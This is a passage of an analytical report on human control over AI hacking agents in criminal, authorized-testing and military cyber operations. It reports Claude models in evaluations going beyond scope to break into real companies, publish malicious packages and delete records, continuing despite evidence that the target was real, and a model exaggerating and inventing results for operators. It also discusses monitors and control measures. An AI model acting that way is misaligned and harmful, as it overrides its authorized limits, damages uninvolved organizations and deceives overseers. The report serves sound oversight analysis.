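Setting a rule in advance also gives control only as far as the agents follow it. The PaperCut attacker clearly wanted to leave 28 countries alone, presumably to avoid trouble with their governments. GreyNoise does not explain what went wrong. One possibility is that the agents judged a server's country from its internet address, which can mislead when a company rents computers abroad. A person who looked up the server's owner might have caught this error.

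That check would have been practical, taking about six and a half hours at one minute for each of the 395 organizations.

The campaign may also have had more supervision than its speed suggests. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which draws on files the attacker left exposed, describes a tool that was reviewed and tested before it ran on progressively larger sets of targets. The files do not show whether a person or a model did the reviewing, but they do record the user interrupting the work. An attacker who tries a tool on a few victims before widening the attack has several chances to stop, even without an approval gate.

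### What operators gain

Speed is the clearest gain. The PaperCut attacker went from an empty workspace to a first real break-in in just under four hours. GreyNoise recounts that once the full campaign began, the agents compromised at least 11 organizations in 26 seconds, too fast for anyone to approve each one. Lazzaroni describes another case, in which a multi-agent platform called ARTEX produced 27 recorded events in 23 seconds while it tested what it could do in a victim's cloud.

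Approval delays matter because attackers who use published fixes must act before owners install them. Security researchers produced working attacks on PaperCut within a day of the flaws' disclosure, as Riley notes, so rival attackers could too. If a request waits for approval over a weekend, many owners have time to update their software.

Dropping approval gates also lets one operator attack far more victims, because the number no longer depends on how fast a person can review requests. But GreyNoise found that the attacker gained full administrative control of the network at only 12 of the 395 victims, about 3 percent. A person working on the other networks might have done better, or the attacker may have had no interest in them.

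The third gain is saved labor. Costello told Information Age that AI lowers the cost of work for which smaller criminal groups might previously have needed a specialist. Approvals take skilled time, which such groups lack. Some operators prepare instead, as the attacker in Google's credential-harvesting case did by writing the agents' instructions in advance.

### What they lose

Without approval gates, nobody catches an agent's mistakes before it acts on them. After the maker of PHP, a language used for websites, fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. An operator who lets agents try everything will run many nonworking exploits like these.

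Failed attempts may be acceptable in a mass attack, because one failure among a thousand websites matters little. The server's response also shows whether an attempt worked, so nobody has to read a report. Errors that look like success are more dangerous to the operator. Examples are knaithe's file server and the lost encryption key in the first JADEPUFFER attack.

Operators also give up stealth. According to Riley, Google found that unrestricted autonomous attacks leave a noisy trail that makes them easier to detect. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise found that agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. A defender who sees 27 permission tests in 23 seconds can be fairly sure that no employee is running them.

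Approvals are less certain to make the agents quieter. GTG-1002 had approval gates, yet its agents made several requests per second between approvals. Much of the noise comes from how agents carry out a step, which an operator does not control by approving "explore the network". Telling the agents to work slowly might reduce noise more than approving their steps, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that made them attractive.

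Finally, operators lose control over who gets attacked. The PaperCut attacker hit organizations in countries they had meant to avoid, and knaithe's agent picked servers without checking who owned them. A criminal who will take money from anyone can tolerate this, but a spy usually wants to get into a particular ministry. Breaking into 400 printer servers could alert the ministry's defenders without getting the spy inside.

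### Will the gates last?

These cases may show that gates are a temporary response to unreliable agents. GTG-1002's operators had to check results in 2025 because Claude exaggerated and invented them. As agents improve, the checks find fewer mistakes but take just as long. Suppose a review takes six minutes and catches 80 percent of mistakes, and each mistake wastes two hours. If one proposal in ten is bad, the review saves 9.6 minutes on average, more than the six it takes. If one in 50 is bad, it saves less than two minutes, so a rational operator would drop it.

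Google told reporters that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", and Matthews adds that the company expects better technology to reduce the need for human involvement. Unit 42 makes a similar argument from a weaker result, knaithe's failed session, which it says matters because of where such work is heading.

Google's reports described no autonomous systems in September and one in November, but this may not reflect a change in what attackers do. Google learned of exploit_agent from an exposed server, and the system may have been running before anyone found it. knaithe's logs and the PaperCut files also came from machines left open to the internet. Operators who leave machines exposed may also be unusually careless about approvals, while careful attackers, with or without gates, are harder to find. These cases show that some attackers work without gates, but they can't be used to estimate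 how many do.

The other reading is that operators will keep the decisions they care about most, as Anthropic found them doing in 2026, however good the agents become. Even an agent that never invents a password needs its operator to tell it whether angering a foreign government is acceptable.

Other attackers seem to be automating selectively. Google saw one attacker use a multi-agent framework called CAIRN in an intrusion against the US aerospace sector, and another use a customized platform to scan organizations across Asia. Riley describes such frameworks as automating separate steps of live intrusions, which leaves room for people to decide what happens between steps. Costello thinks government-backed groups still have an advantage in long, targeted operations, where one wrong move can waste months of work.

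The two readings concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they appear to. Operators can stop checking whether an attack works and still choose whom to attack. They can also make that choice without an approval gate, by setting rules in advance. The PaperCut attacker wrote down a preference about countries beforehand, and if the agents had followed it perfectly, there would have been little left to approve. The remaining disagreement is over whether operators can write rules that capture what they want completely enough to stop watching. For mass attacks on websites they probably can, because they want little more than access to as many sites as possible. A spy's priorities are harder to write down and may change with what the agents find.

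knaithe's campaign fits both readings. The agent attacked Chinese systems indiscriminately, while knaithe worked by hand for several days against a government body in Malaysia, refining the method and returning through proxies to hide where the attack came from. knaithe may have kept that target because it mattered more. But the agent had not broken into anything, so knaithe may simply have had no agent good enough to trust with it. Watching whether knaithe handed over such targets after getting a better agent would help to separate the two explanations.

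## Human control in authorized testing and military cyber operations

Criminals decide for themselves how closely to supervise their AI agents. In authorized testing and military operations, a client or commander can require the operator to supervise agents more closely, and can set limits to protect people outside the operation. But many of those limits assume that a person will do the hacking, and some work poorly when agents do it.

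### What a client and a tester agree

In a penetration test, a client hires someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Doing this without permission is a crime in most countries, so the two sides normally agree in writing on what the tester may do. The scope lists the systems and actions the client allows. The rules of engagement cover details such as the hours of testing, any banned techniques and how to report an urgent finding. Both sides usually name emergency contacts, the client can order the tester to stop, and the tester keeps a log.

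| Arrangement | Does it assume a human tester's pace? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | No | A list of permitted systems applies at any speed, though a person is more likely to ask about an unclear entry |
| Banned techniques | No | A ban also applies at any speed, if the agents follow it |
| Testing hours | Partly | The client's staff expect roughly the traffic that one tester can produce in a night |
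| Emergency contacts | Yes | Little more usually goes wrong while one person makes a phone call |
| Stop order | Yes | A human tester can simply stop typing |
| Log | Partly | Software can record everything the agents do, but nobody can read it as fast as they produce it |

Suppose a client's server crashes and the tester's emergency contact takes ten minutes to answer the phone. A human tester who caused the crash would probably have noticed and stopped by then. Agents making two requests per second would have sent another 1,200 in that time, unless somebody had programmed them to pause when a server stops responding.

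The client can veto the agents' actions by ordering the test to stop, but this works only if the order arrives before the agents do something irreversible. A switch that halts every agent at once would protect the client better than a phone number to call.

### How many research systems keep a gate

Researchers who build offensive agents usually leave out approval gates. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) covers 274 papers and rates the autonomy of 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems. These counts include only systems that handle stages of either offensive or defensive work, and exclude systems that could serve both.

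| Level | What the system does | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only makes recommendations | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | Assists a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | Does parts of the work alone, but needs approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

Shahriar and colleagues counted every system below level 3 as keeping some form of approval gate. On that basis, 8 of 47 offensive systems (17.0 percent) kept one, compared with 30 of 35 defensive systems (85.7 percent).

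This definition of a gate is generous because it includes systems that only make recommendations, which take no action for anyone to approve. Only Level 2 is defined as requiring agents to stop for approval, and it accounts for 10.6 percent of the offensive systems and 28.6 percent of the defensive ones. If only Level 2 counts, gates are still more common in defensive systems, but less than three times as common instead of five times.

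The levels also describe how much authority designers gave a system, which may differ from how people use it. Offensive research agents often run in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no real victims, so requiring human approval would only slow the experiment. Defensive agents more often assist working security teams, where a mistake can disconnect a colleague's computer. The survey therefore doesn't reliably show how often paid testers approve their agents' actions.

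Few papers cover the steps in which a client would most want a say. Shahriar and colleagues found 52 papers on discovering flaws and 50 on exploiting them, but only three on exfiltration and two on keeping access to a system after breaking in.

### XBOW's reviewers came after the attack

Some commercial testers put a person at the end of the process. XBOW is an AI penetration tester that by June 2025 had topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to find flaws in their systems and pay for valid reports. Its makers described it as "fully autonomous" and needing no human input.

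Mayoral-Vilches (2025) notes in *Cybersecurity AI* that XBOW's security team reviewed the system's reports before submitting them, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. The system had produced about 1,060 findings. Automated checks had already tested many of them, for example by opening a web page in a browser to see whether code planted by the agent ran. Sometimes a second AI model checked the first one's result.

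By the time a person reviewed a finding, the agents had already probed the company's system. The attack was over, so the reviewer had good evidence for rejecting a false report before it wasted the company's time. But if an agent had crashed a website or gone outside the test's scope, the reviewer could only have found out afterward.

Mayoral-Vilches, whose company develops a competing tool, argues that anyone who can veto a system's results is part of that system, so XBOW was only semi-autonomous. This is right about the reports, but the attacks themselves relied on permission the companies had given in advance and on whatever limits XBOW's makers had built in.

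He also warns that customers who take the word "autonomous" literally may reduce supervision when they most need it. In 2026, Anthropic and one of its contractors made a related mistake by trusting the test environment too much.

### Tests that broke into real companies

AI companies measure how well their models can hack before releasing them. Anthropic did this partly with capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional organization's machine and find a hidden piece of information. During four of these exercises, Claude models broke into real organizations' systems.

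#### What the supervisors believed

A misconfiguration left the exercises connected to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular both thought there was no connection, and Anthropic told Claude so in its prompts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

That belief made other precautions look unnecessary. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could search, and nobody followed the runs closely enough to notice what was happening. The models also ran without the safeguards that block hacking in the released versions, which is standard in such tests because they are meant to measure what a model can do.

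Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September 2026. Together with the July account, it gives this picture:

| Model | What it did on the real internet | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | No run stopped because the company was real, though the model recognized that it was |
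| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The public software library's own security system removed the package after about an hour |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
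| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not published |

No supervisor intervened in any of the cases with a published ending, although the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. A person following one would have had plenty of time to understand it and end it. The people in charge also had the power to stop the tests and, at a company that studies AI hacking, presumably the competence to judge them. They lacked one of the four conditions for effective control, accurate information.

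In the Opus 4.6 case, the model apparently tried to quit and had no way to do so, whereas a human tester who finds that an exercise makes no sense can call the emergency contact. Anthropic has not yet investigated this incident as thoroughly as the others, so the details may change, but an agent clearly needs some way to stop and ask for help.

#### When they found out

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. This led Anthropic to begin checking its own records on July 23. It found signs that Claude had reached the internet and halted all its hacking tests that day. Anthropic identified three incidents the next day, and on July 27 it notified Irregular and the affected organizations. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

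The earliest of those three incidents dated from April, so it went undiscovered for about three months. The fourth happened in January and took longer to find. The first search, which covered about 141,000 runs, missed a set of records in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found the incident in August while collecting records for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

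Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from those statements.

The new conclusion rests largely on experiments that restarted the models partway through a run with altered evidence. Mythos 5 mostly continued its attack even when researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw individual results without the earlier history were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When GTG-1002's operators asked Claude whether it was sure, they risked getting an answer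 biased in the same way.

#### What they changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new practices for its own tests and for outside firms that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards:

- Every prompt states which targets and actions are in scope. It tells the model not to use the internet, instead of asserting that no connection exists.
- Testers verify the isolation before each evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision.
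- Testers confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere when it doesn't.
- A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

Stating the scope should help with some models. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack on a real company much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized. But written limits are not enough. In a re-created exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models misbehaved in about 30 percent of their tests.

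The monitor therefore handles most of what a human veto could not. Anthropic's own version blocks a suspicious action before it runs and tells a person afterward, so control depends on the monitor rather than on how quickly that person reacts. Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents. It also found that another type of monitor, which reviews the model's written reasoning later, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to the same conclusion as the model, that the environment was simulated.

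Most real penetration tests also can't isolate the agents, because the agents need to reach the client's systems. On August 4, testers at the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after they had deliberately given it internet access. For tests that need a connection, Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its scope. Commercial testers would want to know this before starting work on a client's network.

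### Who approves a military cyber operation

Military operators do not have the target's permission, so their authority has to come from their own government. In the United States, the president delegates some of this authority to the secretary of defense. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the first Trump administration delegated additional powers to the secretary in 2018 for certain military cyber operations.

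In 2018, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 delegated authority for military cyber operations to the Defense Department. The delegation was meant to help Cyber Command, the military's hacking organization, act faster, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. The trade newsletter PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* adds that the memorandum let the department begin operations without first getting White House approval.

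These sources establish who can authorize an operation, but not how much one authorization covers. Approving an attack on a particular network could leave the decision about each later login to the operator or an AI agent.

A civilian program from August 2026 has more detailed public rules. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows vetted companies to hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. One official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security run the program, and they must review every proposed package of operations and approve it in writing before a company acts. They cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

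A company that discovers it has gone beyond its approval, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and immediately notify the government. Like a penetration tester's emergency contacts, this rule helps only after somebody notices the problem, and an agent could go through many systems before then.

Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the White House memorandum does not rule out using agents. The article proposes extra conditions for them, including realistic testing, live monitoring, a way to shut the agents down, tamper-proof logs and a narrower choice of targets. Several of these match measures Anthropic adopted after its own tests went wrong.

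#### The exemption for cyber tools

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment and weapons that have performed reliably in realistic conditions. But it expressly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so a hacking agent does not have to meet these requirements under that policy. The law of war still applies to how the military uses such an agent in an armed conflict.

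The exemption matters more now that the Army wants autonomous hacking agents. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents showing that the military is trying to deploy them against its adversaries. In August, TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* reported that the Army's agents were already doing specialized cyber work under human supervision, while commanders decided which operational risks machines could handle.

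If commanders decide by category, they approve types of action in advance instead of each action as it comes up. The arrangement also seems unsettled. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank told an audience in October that Army Cyber Command was constantly refining human oversight of AI (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

#### Britain's chain of responsibility

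Britain has published more about human responsibility for its cyber operations than most countries, although not specifically about AI agents. Its National Cyber Force combines staff from the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. According to its *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), ministers approve the force's activities, and the foreign and defence secretaries are jointly accountable for them. Operations also need warrants or authorizations under the relevant laws.

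Before authorization, a plan goes through several approval stages covering its feasibility, benefits and risks. The force says operations can take a long time to plan and then require quick decisions, so it promises clarity about "where responsibility lies for sign off at any given point".

It also commits to predictable and controllable capabilities. That is harder to promise with an AI agent than with ordinary attack software, because an agent chooses its own steps and may act differently each time. The document does not discuss AI, so it does not settle whether a minister could approve an objective and let an agent choose the steps.

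### Is human review a handicap?

Some writers think a government that requires human review will lose to one that doesn't. The Cipher Brief argues that when an opponent's AI can build an attack in minutes, a defender's review may be "the step that ensures we lose".

Sutton (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that those who adopt AI first in cyber operations would gain an advantage over those who follow quickly. This is an argument for adopting AI soon, but a military can do so without removing human approvals.

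The argument is strongest for defenders, yet defensive systems are the ones that usually keep a person involved. Shahriar and colleagues attribute this to the risk that an automated response, such as quarantining a machine or cutting off a network, could seriously disrupt the organization the system is supposed to protect. A defender has to weigh that risk against the damage an attacker could do while a person reviews the response.

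The delay from human approval matters to an attacker mainly when an opportunity is about to disappear. If the target will fix a flaw in four hours, a six-minute review uses 2.5 percent of the available time, but waiting a day for an official with the right authority means missing the opportunity. Most of the delay in such a case comes from finding someone with the authority to approve the operation. The United States reduced such delays in 2018 by delegating the decision to a less senior person, which kept it in human hands.

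The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* accepts that human involvement takes time, but argues that the delay can produce more accurate judgments. It holds that only people can assess whether an attack's harm is proportionate. Even if that is true, the delay has no benefit when the reviewer approves the request without examining it.

#### Approving bounded actions in advance

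In a chapter of *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), DW, a National Cyber Force official writing in a personal capacity, argues instead for doing the review before speed matters. Britain currently aims for "precise" operations. If one misses, planners have to start again, and the target may fix the exploited flaw within hours. DW would replace precision with proportionality. Planners would set boundaries in advance, and autonomous tools could quickly switch to new targets within them.

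DW notes that under existing British defence policy, rigorous human control over AI does not always require someone to watch in real time, although that part of the policy concerns defensive uses.

Under the four conditions, advance approval resembles the standing instructions that some attackers write, because the person approving has plenty of time to think but little information about particular targets. Military planners can also use that time to consult lawyers and engineers who would not be available during an operation. The power to stop the agent becomes less certain, because it continues unless software enforces the approved limits or a person halts it.

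Much therefore depends on how the boundary is defined. Software can check whether an address is on a permitted list before an agent connects to it, but it cannot as easily check whether an attack is proportionate. Under the law of war, an attack is proportionate if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and both depend on what the particular server does. If a tool switches to a server that no planner has considered, the tool has to make that judgment, and DW does not explain how it would.

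A narrower version would keep most of the speed. Before the operation began, planners could spend one working week reviewing 40 possible targets, at an hour each. The agents could then switch among those 40 in seconds, but would have to stop and ask before attacking anything else. This arrangement would miss some brief opportunities, but a person would have considered every target.

Someone would still have to test the boundary that limits which systems an agent can reach. Anthropic and Irregular thought their environment was physically sealed and so needed no list of permitted targets, but they did not check it carefully enough. A military agent has to work on networks where its targets sit beside civilian systems, so a mistake in the target list or the software that enforces it could do immediate harm.

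Conrad Prince, a former senior British intelligence official, offers a reason to accept some delay even when it means losing an advantage. In the conclusion to the collection edited by MacColl and colleagues, he concedes that states with few constraints have more options, but argues that democracies need a commitment to responsible behavior to win permission to run such operations. Their approval process therefore has to satisfy ministers, judges and the public as well as help the operation succeed, and a faster process that none of them trusted could end the program.
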